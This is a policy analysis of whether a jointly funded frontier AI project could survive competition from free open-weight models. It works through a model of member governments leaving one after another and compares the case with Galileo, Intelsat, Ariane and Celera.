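| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google's owner) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
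| Zhipu AI | No data | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| OpenAI (futures) | No data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | No data | −1.8% |

DeepSeek had reportedly trained R1 for very little and charged a small fraction of the price of OpenAI's o1. Investors concluded that the world would need fewer chips, so Nvidia's shares fell most. Kimi K3 was nearly as good as the best closed models but not especially cheap. It cost 29% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to run through a standard set of tests, and was only about half as fast. Taboga thinks investors saw another supplier at the existing price, which was worst for companies that sold a similar model and little else. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also make open-weight models but have large businesses around them, hardly moved.

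The evidence for this is thin. It consists of price changes over two or three days, not adjusted for other news, which in July 2026 included company results, a general fall in chip shares and a renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. Anthropic also fits the theory poorly, because it sells little besides its models and yet its futures barely fell. But those futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges before the company went public, so they may be weak evidence either way.

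The first reaction was also a poor forecast. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026, so cheap models did not reduce the demand for chips. Within days of K3's release, Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers because it didn't have enough computing capacity to serve them.

Such a swing could hurt a project that sells shares in stages, even if investors were wrong. A fall like Zhipu's in the week of a sale would reduce the money raised from that sale by 35%, even if the price recovered a year later.

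### If a joint project were the only frontier seller

This evidence comes from a market with several frontier sellers. Competition from other closed models seems to explain much of what happened to OpenAI this autumn, and a project like Forethought's, with a ban on outside training, would face none. It might also take over the existing sellers' customers. Anthropic's third-quarter sales and OpenAI's revenue, both annualised, total about $117 billion.

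That is small next to Forethought's trillion-dollar training run. If a seller with $117 billion of revenue spent the same share on computing as Anthropic did in the second quarter, it would spend about $56 billion a year on training and running models. OpenAI is much further from breaking even, and Forlini cites a report that the company expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year. To fund a trillion-dollar run, even a project that lost no sales to open-weight models would need sales to grow many times over, or governments to pay most of the bill. Today's sales might be enough for the much cheaper training runs that the *Blueprint* projects.

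The project would probably also lose tokens faster than revenue, since this pattern comes from how customers divide up their work. It might lose the low end of the market faster than today's closed sellers, which hold part of it with models such as Gemini Flash and Grok Code Fast 1. If the project sold only an expensive flagship, open-weight models would take that part too. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* describes a pricing model in which buyers with low-value work adopt the cheap open model, buyers with high-value work stay with the closed seller, and the closed seller does best to cut prices for those in between. The project would have to make such cuts carefully, because much of its revenue might come from that middle group.

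A lone seller would also be tempted to charge more for its most capable models. The OpenRouter studies don't show how customers would respond, because they cover a period when competition kept prices down. Tinder and AT&T began moving work to cheaper models when their total bills got large, regardless of the price per token, and higher prices would give more companies large bills sooner.

Industries that might be expected to pay for quality may not do so. On OpenRouter in late 2025, customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation (getting web pages to rank higher in search results) and $0.16 for legal work. Law firms with a lot of money at stake probably buy elsewhere. Still, anyone planning a project that relies on regulated professions paying a premium would want evidence that some already do.

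Finally, a monopoly would change what happens after a bad release. When GPT-6.2 disappointed people, they could switch to a frontier model from Anthropic or Google. Customers of a joint project would have only its older models and open-weight ones. Some would wait for the next version, but others would try an open-weight model for the first time and might find it good enough.

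## Why governments might stop paying, and why they might not

A member government is in much the same position as the companies that have moved work to cheap models. It pays into the joint project every year, and it could stop paying and run a free model at home. Suppose membership is worth V a year to a government, its contribution is c, and the free model would be worth O. The government has a reason to stay as long as

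V − c > O.

V covers everything that membership brings, including things without a market price, such as votes. A better free model raises O.

### How one departure can cause another

Suppose a project costs $10 billion a year and five countries pay $2 billion each. At first the free model is worth $1 billion a year to each of them, and they all stay. Then a developer publishes a better one, worth $2 billion a year. The table shows what each country has left after paying its share. A country stays only if that amount is more than the $2 billion it would get from the free model.

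| Country | Value of membership | Left with five members | Left with four members | Left with three members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $9.0bn | $7.0bn | $6.5bn | $5.7bn |
| B | $6.8bn | $4.8bn | $4.3bn | $3.5bn |
| C | $6.0bn | $4.0bn | $3.5bn | $2.7bn |
| D | $4.4bn | $2.4bn | $1.9bn | |
| E | $3.5bn | $1.5bn | | |

E leaves because the free model is now the better deal. D would have stayed at the old price, but E's departure raises D's share to $2.5 billion, so D leaves too. The other three pay $3.3 billion each, two-thirds more than they originally paid, and are still better off staying. This outcome depends heavily on how much C values membership. If C valued it at $5 billion instead of $6 billion, C would also leave, B would follow, and A would have to pay $10 billion for something worth $9 billion.

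The others could prevent all of this by letting E pay $1.4 billion. They would each pay $2.15 billion, and both E and D would stay. But every member would then have a reason to say it is about to leave, and nobody can check what membership is worth to a government. The remaining members could instead keep paying $2 billion each and accept a smaller budget, but then the project would build a worse model and membership would be worth less to all of them.

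Leicht would make members who leave forfeit their stake in the laboratory. In the example, E would stay if its stake were worth more than $0.5 billion a year. But a better free model also lowers the project's expected profits and therefore the value of the stake, so the penalty shrinks just as members have more reason to leave.

### Access and sovereignty

Of the reasons for joining, access for firms and public services is probably the one that free models weaken most. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* argues that national plans may depend on working out which uses need only "good enough" AI and which need the frontier. Most of a tax office's work needs only "good enough" AI. Even in industrial research, a delay of a few months may not matter much. In a June 2026 interview, Leicht told Reed that getting a new material a few months late makes little difference if a product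 takes 24 months to reach the market. He expects the delay to matter more as research and manufacturing speed up.

Sovereignty is more complicated. In June the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its Mythos and Fable models. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic had announced access for institutions in 15 partner countries less than two weeks earlier. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) adds that Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the order.

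The episode is a strong argument for a joint project, but it is also an argument for open weights. ChinaTechNews' *Let’s make China work for us, securely* (2026), a reposted Indian opinion piece, points out that a ministry using Claude sends every query to a company under American jurisdiction. It suggests that a Chinese model on Indian hardware might leave India more independent. The Chinese government is promoting the same idea. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) reports that Xi Jinping opened a Shanghai AI conference in July by pledging to support open-source models and provide AI as an "international public good".

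*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, argues that relying on foreign open models is much better than relying on foreign closed ones, but can still leave a country dependent. It describes four strategies: specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, sharing with other countries, and hedging between several suppliers. Open models make hedging easier, and a country that hedges doesn't need a joint project, but it does need skilled staff and may annoy all its suppliers at once. According to the paper, the main appeal of sharing is that a group is harder to isolate or coerce, a protection that a downloaded model doesn't offer.

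The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that uncritical use of Chinese open-weight models replaces one dependency with another. This is a fair worry about future models, but a joint project wouldn't make its members fully independent either. Leicht's project would need about three million advanced American chips, and American coding agents to get started. A government that only runs a finished model needs far fewer chips, so it may be less exposed to American pressure than one that tries to build a model.

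### Singapore builds on Qwen, South Korea forbids it

TechNode's *Singapore’s national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba’s Qwen* (2025) describes the best-known case of a government adopting Chinese open weights. The switch seems less complete than the headline suggests. *National Multimodal LLM Programme*, a page from IMDA, the Singaporean agency responsible, lists Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Qwen as bases for the country's SEA-LION models. GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* adds a fourth, the Swiss model Apertus.

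Singapore does use Qwen, though, and continued to in 2026. *Qwen SEA LION v4.5 27B IT*, AI Singapore's technical description of a model from May, explains that the team started from a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters and distilled a much larger Qwen model into it, using material in English and regional languages such as Malay, Tamil and Thai. The team did no pre-training of its own. The model runs on a single Nvidia H100 chip. AI Singapore warns that it has not aligned the model for safety, so each ministry or company that uses it must do that itself.

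Singapore budgeted S$70 million, or about US$54 million, for SEA-LION and a second family of models, according to Tan (2025) in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*. That is only 2% of what the *Blueprint* expects one leading training run to cost in 2027. It is less clear what Singapore got for the money. When a member of parliament asked for performance measures, the digital ministry, MDDI (2026), gave no figures but replied that engineers had gained skills and that the central bank and the Indonesian company GoTo had built applications.

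Some governments, however, evidently want to own the whole model, even when a free component works. South Korea's national programme requires developers to train their models from scratch, and in January 2026 it disqualified the internet company Naver, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, explains that Naver had used Qwen's vision and audio encoders, the parts that turn pictures and sound into something the model can process. Naver would otherwise have gone through to the next round.

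South Korea's example may still be bad news for a joint project. SemiAnalysis thinks the results so far suggest that training a decent model from scratch costs less than most people assume. If so, a fairly rich country can have its own model without sharing control, which gives it another alternative to membership.

Smaller European countries have mostly adapted somebody else's model. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts six national projects built wholly or partly on models from France's Mistral, including ones in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland. None of these governments had been offered a seat in a frontier project. Their choices therefore show that they find open weights useful, but not how many would give up a membership they already had.

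### Contracts, votes and safety

A government that joins for industrial contracts loses little directly when open-weight models improve, because a free model doesn't provide a data centre in Finland or research jobs in Warsaw. Governments care a great deal about such contracts. Brookings complains that EU members compete over where the computers go, whose company leads and who gets the jobs. But the members' own contributions pay for the contracts, and more than half of Leicht's budget goes on chips and the buildings to house them. Much of that would presumably go to Nvidia, so the average member would get back less in contracts than it put in.

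Downloading a model also gives a government no say over the most powerful systems. If frontier models keep getting better at things like breaking into computer networks, a vote on who may use them becomes more valuable. This argument applies fully only to a project that leads the field. A middle-power laboratory that trailed OpenAI would give its members a say over perhaps the fourth-best model. Governments can also seek influence in cheaper ways. Stanciuc reported that 21 leaders called in September for a mandatory testing and oversight body. Such a body would not require any of them to train a model.

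Free models weaken one safety argument for a joint project, because they leave it less time to pause if its systems become dangerous. They strengthen another by putting capable AI in the hands of criminals and hostile states. The Centre for Future Generations points out that users can easily remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that the spread of these models is already stretching existing rules to their limits. Governments therefore have more need for testing, quick repairs to vulnerable software, and perhaps defensive models better than any that attackers can download.

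Some governments are already acting on this. In September the South Korean government chose a consortium led by Naver, a company it had disqualified in January, to build a national cybersecurity model (The Korea Times, 2026). In April Britain's technology secretary said the country would work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) concludes from past cyber crises that middle powers are stronger when they work together.

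However, safety counts towards V only if a government would lose it by leaving. If the project makes the world's software more secure, countries that contribute nothing benefit too. E could leave and keep most of that benefit, but A couldn't count on doing the same, because its departure might end the project. The spread of open models can thus make a joint project more valuable to its members as a group without giving the smaller ones much more reason to pay. The project could reserve early warnings and defensive tools for members, but this would leave everyone else's computers less secure, probably including those of some members' suppliers.

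The same problem affects access if the project gives its models away, as Taylor and Tan propose. They cite the precedent of a coalition that pooled computers in Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore and Australia to offer the Apertus model free worldwide. That was fairly cheap, but frontier training runs cost far more, and a finance minister would ask why the country should pay for a model it could download anyway.

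### What governments have signed and what they have paid for

Governments have joined alliances much more readily than they have funded models. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI, has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization started in July with 29 founding members, but neither it nor Pax Silica is a project to build a frontier model.

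The money committed so far is much less than frontier AI costs. According to Brookings, only about half of the EU's €10 billion for gigafactories comes from Brussels, and national budgets have to cover the rest. In Japan, 44 companies and organisations have invested in Noetra, which develops models for robots and factories. Its planned cluster would have about 27,500 chips, less than 1% of the number in Leicht's plan, though they are a newer type. Brookings estimates that even a middle-power effort limited to industrial AI would need several hundred billion dollars, while the most plausible sources could provide tens of billions.

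Free models can explain only part of this shortfall. Brookings mostly blames national rivalry and budget rules, which would be obstacles even without open-weight models. Changes to the EU's long-term budget need unanimity, and repayments on its pandemic borrowing begin in 2028. Brookings also says that near-frontier Chinese models weaken the commercial case for "spending heavily to reproduce another general-purpose foundation model".

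### Voters and American pressure

Leicht thinks politics could end a frontier project however good the free models are. He told Reed that probably no treasury would happily pay for its share, because the project has no clear buyers for its model and both voters and Washington could stop it. Deploying a frontier model might take two years, and Leicht expects the original enthusiasm to fade and AI to become less popular in that time, so governments would be asking voters to pay for a technology that worries them. That request would be no easier to make if a free model were already writing a hospital's letters.

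The United States could respond with tariffs, less intelligence sharing or limits on chip exports. It could also tempt members away one at a time. Leicht imagines it offering Britain large data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join in the first place. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, which says that Pax Silica's signatories cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The immediate target seems to be the Chinese organisation, but the draft doesn't name China, and its wording could also cover a middle-power project. Reuters couldn't establish whether the department would send it.

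Cheap models make this kind of pressure more effective. In the example, D has $2.4 billion left as a member while all five countries belong. If the free model is worth $1 billion to D, Washington must offer more than $1.4 billion a year in investment or tariff relief to draw it away. If the free model is worth $2 billion, anything above $0.4 billion is enough. So even a free model that wouldn't break up the project by itself could make it much cheaper for somebody else to do so.

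American pressure can also push countries together. Leicht suggests that another cut-off or two like the one in June might bring in governments that would refuse today. He also argues that the G7 countries other than the United States, together with a few allies, could afford $500 billion, and that Germany alone has taken on special debt packages of a similar size. He doubts that they are willing to spend it.

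Whether open weights are an adequate alternative depends on how much the frontier matters. Leicht argues that paying for a *fast-follower*, a developer that stays a few months behind the frontier, makes little sense. On this argument, if Washington withholds the best models, second-best ones won't protect anyone, and if it doesn't, countries can import what they need. The argument is weaker against a free model, which is worth having in either case because it costs so little. But it suggests that open weights would help least if Washington withheld the best models, which is when governments would most want a project of their own.

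Guy Ward-Jackson of the Tony Blair Institute calls national frontier models "a distraction for most governments", because they would fall behind within months, and considers open source middle powers' strongest source of leverage. That criticism applies more to one country acting alone than to a coalition with $500 billion. Even Leicht mostly favours a cheaper course. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and perhaps lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

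### If developers stop publishing

Developers may stop publishing the open weights that a government relies on. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* warned that many national projects would have to build on something else if Meta kept its future frontier models closed. Meta has since published a weaker model. CNAS, an American security think tank, saw a potential shift away from openness in the export controls that Beijing drafted in October, even though the draft treats open-source releases leniently.

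Downloaded copies keep working, and Singapore builds on four base models, which protects it if one developer stops releasing open weights. If all of them stopped, a government that was six months behind the frontier with the last free model would be 18 months behind a year later. That would hardly matter for writing tax letters, but it could be dangerous for defending a power grid.

This risk can change the membership calculation substantially. Suppose that a country which leaves can't easily rejoin, and that the free model's value would fall from $2 billion a year to $0.5 billion if new releases stopped. If the chance of releases stopping is one in ten, the free option is worth $1.85 billion a year on average. E still leaves, but D, which has $1.9 billion left after E's departure, now stays. E would stay only if the chance were more than one in three. Modest doubt about the supply of free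 models may therefore be enough to stop further departures after the first, but not to prevent the first.

This kind of insurance works only if governments buy it early. Brookings warns that Europe could spend several more years debating a project while American and Chinese platforms become too embedded to replace. By then, ministers would also be reluctant to disrupt services that people use. The EU doesn't expect its first gigafactories to operate until about mid-2028, and Noetra's main robotics model is due around 2030.

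Waiting also raises the price. Leicht expects the cost of his project to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, which would already put it at roughly $600 billion in December 2026. That figure is a guess based on another guess, but a rising cost is plausible while frontier training keeps getting more expensive. Good free models make each delay feel harmless. If developers then stopped releasing them, a government that had waited would have to pay the higher price and run an ageing model for two years or more while the new laboratory caught up.

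## Earlier joint projects and sellers that met a cheaper rival

Governments have had to decide before whether to keep paying for something that a rival offers free or cheaply. Europe's navigation satellites (Galileo), the first global communications satellites (Intelsat) and Europe's main rocket (Ariane) were all joint projects that needed paying customers and met a cheaper rival. Celera, an American company that sold human genome data, faced the same problem without government backing. Taxpayers took over Galileo, private investors bought Intelsat, Ariane still depends on subsidies, and Celera moved into another business.

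### Galileo and the free GPS signal

When EU governments approved Galileo in 2001, they hoped companies would pay for most of it. Public money would fund the development, and a group of companies would then hold a concession, a long contract to finish the system, run it and earn money from it. Taxpayers would cover at most a third of the cost of deploying the satellites, according to the European Commission's *Galileo at a Cross-Road* (2007).

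The American GPS system already provided a free signal to everyone, and the United States planned to add more free services from 2013, so Europe's Galileo system had little to charge for. The European Commission's *Progressing Galileo* (2007) forecast revenue of €9.1 billion over 20 years, give or take several billion, with none of it from ordinary use of Galileo's open signal. More than half would come from special uses of that signal, such as authenticated positions for charging road tolls. Another 29% would come from a restricted service for public authorities, but nobody knew how much they would use it.

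The Commission also expected satellite navigation to be worth about €450 billion a year worldwide by 2025. Galileo's forecast revenue was about €455 million a year, roughly a thousandth of that. Nearly all the money would go to companies that made receivers or built services on the signal, so Galileo could be very useful to the European economy even if it was a poor business.

Eight companies formed a single bidder in 2005. Talks began in January 2006 and stalled a year later, with the Galileo programme five years behind schedule. The companies wanted the EU to cover the risk that customers wouldn't come, although the plan assumed that the companies would bear it. European Sources Online's *Galileo public-private partnership crashes to earth* reports a joke by Jean-Jacques Dordain, then head of the European Space Agency (ESA), that each side in such a partnership expects the other to pay.

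Free GPS was part of the trouble, but the Commission mostly blamed the companies, which quarrelled over who would do which work and couldn't agree on a common position. The two sides also failed to settle who would pay if the design didn't work. The Commission was a party to the failed talks, so it had some reason to blame the companies, but it also admitted that public oversight had been weak.

On 8 June 2007 EU ministers ended the talks. The Commission then proposed €3.4 billion of public money for 2007–2013, when the EU budget had set aside only about €1 billion. On its own rough estimates, this was the cheaper course in the long run:

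| | Public money needed, 2007–2013 | Total public commitment to 2030 | Net public cost after revenue, in 2007 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with the concession | €2.4bn | €11–12bn | €1.8bn |
| Buy all 30 satellites publicly, then hire an operator | €3.4bn | €9–10bn | €1.0bn |

The concession would have cost more because the EU would have had to guarantee the companies' debts and profits while keeping most of the risk. The same could happen to an AI project that attracts investors with government promises to buy its services. If investors doubt that anyone else will buy, governments will have to promise to buy enough to cover both the cost of the model and the investors' profit. They might do better to pay for the model themselves.

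Political support for Galileo outlasted the business case. The Commission argued that without it Europe would depend on American, Russian or Chinese systems with military uses, and that revenue should count as an extra benefit. Europe had already spent €2.5 billion. Inside GNSS's *Galileo’s New PPP* reports that about 80% of 25,664 EU citizens polled endorsed a European system, though the Commission's transport department had ordered the poll and released it days before the ministers met. The EU went ahead with public money, and Galileo began offering services in 2016.

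### Intelsat was still profitable when its members gave it up

Intelsat, the model for Forethought's proposed AI project, had a much more secure income. Each member country named a telecommunications company, usually state-owned, to pay its share of the costs. Katkin (2005), in *Communication Breakdown?*, explains that this share depended on use. The United States accounted for 22% of the traffic in 1999, so its company, Comsat, paid about 22% of the capital and owned about the same share of the system. According to the OECD, these owners were also the main customers, historically accounting for over 90% of use. They had few alternatives, because the treaty allowed Intelsat to object to any new satellite system that would do it "significant economic harm".

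The United States, Intelsat's largest member, ended this protection after President Reagan decided in 1984 that the country needed competing international satellites. All 108 other members backed a resolution urging countries not to take part in such systems between America and Europe, but Intelsat never formally used its veto. Katkin doubts that it could have enforced a veto against a determined member.

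PanAmSat launched the first private American satellite for international services in 1988, the same year that AT&T completed the first fibre-optic cable across an ocean. *Telecommunications* (1996), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that such cables reached 37 countries in 1988 and nearly 100 by 1996. They were often cheaper than satellites, and calls sounded better without the echo and delay. By 1996 they carried three times as much American overseas telephone traffic as satellites did, excluding Canada and Mexico. Intelsat still led in television broadcasts across oceans because no competitor had as much satellite capacity or as many ground stations. Like frontier AI sellers, Intelsat lost the high-volume work first and kept the jobs that rivals couldn't yet do.

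Intelsat remained profitable after losing so much telephone traffic. According to *Intelsat reports lower profits* (2003), it made $499 million on sales of about $1.1 billion in 2001, the year its members privatised it. Profit fell to $274 million in 2002, which the company blamed on a general slump in telecommunications. Satellite Today's *Intelsat Targets Niche Markets* (2003) reports that customers were using only 63% of its satellites' capacity in early 2003, and that two important customers had filed for bankruptcy.

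So falling revenue can't be the main reason governments gave up control of Intelsat. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that rich countries had stopped needing it. Competition forced Intelsat to cut its prices in rich countries, and its rule against price discrimination spread those cuts to poor ones, where it could have charged much more. The United States had wanted a shared system partly to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and that reason no longer applied either.

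Intelsat's competitors wanted it privatised because it paid no national taxes and couldn't be sued. Its own managers wanted the same change because they thought the treaty made Intelsat a weak competitor. It had to serve every country, could sell only wholesale satellite capacity, and needed agreement among more than 140 members to change course. A joint AI project would probably face similar complaints from private developers, who would resent its privileges, and from its own managers, who would find it hard to change prices quickly when an open-weight model came out.

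GAO reported in 1996 that nearly all of Intelsat's member governments still wanted to keep some intergovernmental structure, mainly to guarantee service. They agreed on a compromise in 1999, and in 2000 Congress added pressure by barring Intelsat from expanding its American services until it privatised.

According to Hecker (2005), in *Telecommunications*, Intelsat transferred virtually all its assets and debts to a new company on 18 July 2001, and the old owners received shares in proportion to what they had invested. A small treaty organisation with no satellites of its own remained to make sure that the company kept serving poor and remote countries. Private investors bought the company for $5 billion in January 2005.

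Intelsat had covered the world by 1969, and its owners were able to sell something valuable, so it was not a failure. But its history shows that a profitable joint project can still lose its members. Forethought's AI project would give the United States 52% of the votes, so a future president who preferred private competition could probably do a great deal to bring it about.

### Ariane and SpaceX

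Europe's Ariane rocket programme began with an American restriction similar to the one on Anthropic's models in June 2026. In 1974 NASA offered to launch French and German communications satellites only if the two countries did not use them commercially. European governments decided they needed their own rocket. According to *La politique des lanceurs spatiaux* (2019), a report by France's public audit office, the Cour des comptes, governments contribute voluntarily to each programme through the European Space Agency, and each gets contracts for its own industry in proportion to what it pays. France provided half of the €4 billion agreed in 2014 for the newest rocket, Ariane 6.

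Income from launches covered much of the running cost. Arianespace, the company that sells the flights, led the world commercial launch market for over two decades, though ESA still had to subsidise Ariane 5 and France twice helped to put new capital into the company. SpaceX took the lead in 2017. It built its Falcon 9 rocket in large numbers on one site, reused the first stage, and earned far more per flight from the American government than from commercial customers. Falcon 9 flew 165 times in 2025, according to *À quoi tient la pérennité du programme de fusées Ariane ?* (Villafranca Izquierdo, 2026). Ariane used to fly four or five times a year and should reach nine or ten flights in 2027.

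Governments intended Ariane 6 to compete with SpaceX and end operating subsidies. To get it ready by 2020, they chose technology engineers already knew well and left out reuse, which European companies didn't believe in at the time. It didn't fly until July 2024. The plan needed at least 11 launches a year, but the French Senate report *Lanceurs spatiaux* described about eight as more likely and predicted that prices would keep falling.

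So the subsidies returned. *Space Summit*, by the French space agency CNES, says that in November 2023 ESA's members agreed to pay up to €340 million a year for Ariane 6 from its 16th flight to its 42nd, which they expected between 2026 and 2030. If those 27 flights take five years, that is up to about €63 million a flight. In return, the manufacturers promised to cut costs by an average of 11%, according to Space Intel Report. De Selding's *ESA* reports that two years later governments committed €2.2 billion to Ariane 6, including subsidies until the 43rd launch.

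These payments continue partly for military reasons. The same design offices and factories produce Ariane and France's nuclear missiles, so work on one preserves skills for the other. Villafranca Izquierdo found no public evidence that money for the rocket pays for missiles, though some other contributors suspect it helps indirectly. France paid 55.6% of the cost of developing Ariane 6 up to its first flight, and Germany paid 20.8%. Germany cares more about getting a return on its money and wants more competition between launch companies.

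Sharing out the jobs keeps other countries involved but makes the rocket more expensive. Each contributor expects work in proportion to its payment, so manufacturers have to spread production over several European sites, while SpaceX builds in one place. A joint AI project that shared out data centres and research jobs in the same way would have more supporters but cost more. That might matter less for AI than for rockets, since code is easier to share between sites than rocket stages, but splitting up a large computing cluster would still be costly.

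Villafranca Izquierdo also argues that Ariane's supporters weaken their case by promising both independence and a competitive product. If governments are buying independence, Ariane doesn't need to beat SpaceX on price. But once its supporters have promised that it will, every lost contract looks like a failure. Several AI proposals make both promises and could have the same problem.

ESA's members have also started to look for alternatives to Ariane. At the same 2023 summit, they agreed to hold a competition among private European rocket companies, with up to €150 million for each winner. This protects Europe's access to space without tying it permanently to one manufacturer. The French audit office had already warned in 2019 that spending on launchers was crowding out other work. Over 2018–2022, France was moving €229 million from other space activities to help pay its ESA contribution.

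### Celera and the free public genome

Celera was founded in 1998 under the scientist Craig Venter to sequence the human genome faster than the publicly funded Human Genome Project. It planned to sell drug companies and universities access to the data, along with software for searching it. Its funding came from its parent company, investors and subscribers.

The public project gave its data away, usually within a day of producing it. Celera added the free data to its own, so for a while it could offer subscribers a more complete sequence than the public one. As the public version improved, subscribers had less reason to pay for the raw sequence. Celera could still charge for its software and analysis, much as an AI company can charge for services built around a model.

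Celera's investors got nervous before most of its customers left. On 14 March 2000, President Clinton and Prime Minister Blair said that scientists everywhere should have free access to the raw genome data, and Celera's shares fell by about a fifth that day. The company found paying subscribers but decided that selling data would never be a big enough business. It turned to drug discovery, and Venter left in January 2002. In 2005, Celera gave its sequence to the public database.

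Unlike Galileo, Celera had no government with a reason to rescue it, since taxpayers had already paid for the free alternative. It survived by using its money, equipment and scientists for something else. Celera is the most worrying of the four cases for investors in a joint AI project, because it delivered the technical results it had promised and still couldn't build a lasting business on them.

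### Why the outcomes differed

The table compares the conditions that seem to have mattered most.

| | Galileo | Intelsat | Ariane | Celera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Some | Little | High for France | None |
| Industrial jobs tied to the project | Many | Fewer | Many | Few |
| Other uses for the assets | Almost none | Private buyers wanted them | The same factories make missiles | Drug research |
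| Could one foreign government cut off the cheaper rival? | Yes | Not easily | Yes | No |
| Outcome | Public rescue | Privatisation | Lasting subsidy | Change of business |

The last condition fits the outcomes best. In the two cases where governments kept paying, the United States could have cut off or restricted the alternative. Intelsat's richer members could choose among several satellite companies and a growing number of cables, so they no longer needed their own system to be sure of a connection. But four cases can't show that this was the decisive reason, especially since the projects whose alternatives could be cut off or restricted also had military value and supported many jobs.

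A downloaded open-weight model is more like the cables than like GPS, because no foreign government can switch it off and several developers publish good ones. Judged by access alone, a joint AI project looks more likely to end up like Intelsat than like Galileo. But frontier AI has more military value than Intelsat had, since armed forces had their own satellites and the treaty kept Intelsat out of specialised military services. A defence ministry might therefore keep paying after a tax office had stopped. It would probably want something in return that open-weight models can't provide, such as better cyber defence.

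Jobs helped Ariane and Galileo because companies in several countries expected work from them. Intelsat did less for its members' factories, because it gave them contracts in proportion to their investment only if their price and quality were competitive. Most of its owners were telephone companies that could use someone else's satellites. An AI laboratory might directly employ only a few thousand people, so few voters would have jobs there. Its data centres would provide work for construction firms and power companies, but they could do the same work for a private developer.

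A project can also survive because its assets have no other use. If ministers had abandoned Galileo, much of the €2.5 billion already spent would have been wasted. Intelsat's owners, by contrast, could sell their satellites to people who wanted to run them. Ariane's factories do have another use, but that use is a reason to keep the rocket. The main asset of a joint AI project would be computer chips, which many companies want to buy or rent. This would make the project a safer investment for its members, but also easier to close. The model would be harder to sell once a free one was nearly as good.

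The sums were also small. Galileo's €3.4 billion was less than 1% of the $500 billion that Leicht estimates for a middle-power frontier project, and it covered seven years instead of four. Ariane 6's subsidy is at most €340 million a year. These cases suggest that European governments could support a laboratory like EFAI, with its initial funding of about €1 billion, for a long time even if it never made money. They provide little evidence about whether governments would do the same for a project a hundred times larger.

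### Slower technologies and rivals that didn't copy

The four cases are a small sample, and it is easy to find examples in the history of technology that support a conclusion already reached. Each case is well documented partly because the project was famous or lasted a long time. Joint projects that governments dropped before building anything would be less likely to attract attention, so this selection may make governments look more loyal to joint projects than they usually are.

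Satellites and rockets also change much more slowly than AI. In 2007 the Commission concluded that a Galileo design based on about ten years of work was still suitable. Ariane 6 took almost ten years from decision to first flight and may fly for many more. A government that rescues such a project gets something useful for a long time. An AI model can fall behind within months, so governments would have to pay for a new one every year or so to keep up. Such repeated spending is closer to Ariane's yearly subsidy than to Galileo's rescue, except that the cost of new frontier models has so far kept rising.

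The rivals in these cases didn't copy the project's output either. A better Galileo signal did not automatically improve GPS, and SpaceX did not build Falcon 9 by studying thousands of Ariane launches. Celera is the nearest to an exception, but it was the paid seller and used its free rival's data. Open-weight developers, however, can distil a frontier model once they can buy enough access to it. Part of any money spent rescuing a joint AI project would therefore improve the free models that had taken its customers, and the members would have to decide whether to accept that.

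## When lost revenue would push the project to race

If its members won't cover a loss, a joint project has to earn the missing money itself. It could do that by widening its quality lead over the free models, so that customers would pay more for its own. How much it must widen that lead depends on its costs and the size of its market.

### The gap that covers the costs

In the earlier calculation, a seller of quality q that faces a free model of quality q₀ earns (q − q₀)/4 per potential buyer. If the market has size M and the project costs C a year, it breaks even when

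q − q₀ = 4C/M.

Suppose the market has size 100 and revenue is in billions of dollars a year. A gap of 2 brings in $50 billion. If the project costs $75 billion a year, it needs a gap of 3.

The gap in quality equals the frontier's yearly progress multiplied by the lag in years. If the frontier gains 6 units of quality a year and open-weight developers are four months behind, the gap is 2 units. The project can raise it to 3 by making progress 50% faster, at 9 units a year, or by lengthening the lag to six months.

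Lost revenue creates pressure to race only when the remaining revenue can't cover the project's fixed costs. Even if the free model took away 80% of its revenue, as in the earlier example, the project would still make a profit if it cost only $40 billion a year, and it could carry on at the same speed.

Anthropic's finances show how such costs arise. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports that many of its customers pay by usage and make no multiyear commitments, while its computing contracts run for years and include minimum payments. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A joint project might also owe fixed payments while its revenue was uncertain. Forethought suggests that governments could commit to buying a very large number of chips at a future date, to reduce the uncertainty for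 Nvidia and for TSMC, which manufactures its chips. This would help get the chips made, but the governments would have to commit the money long before anyone knew how good the free models would be.

The project needs a smaller gap as the market grows and a larger one as its budget grows. If its whole budget grew 2.4-fold a year, as the *Blueprint* projects for leading training runs, the market would have to grow just as fast for a gap of 3 to remain enough.

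Racing also stops making sense if the shortfall is too large. A project that cost $500 billion a year in the same market would need a gap of 20, which no plausible speed-up would provide. Racing is most tempting when the shortfall is moderate and one good release might cover it.

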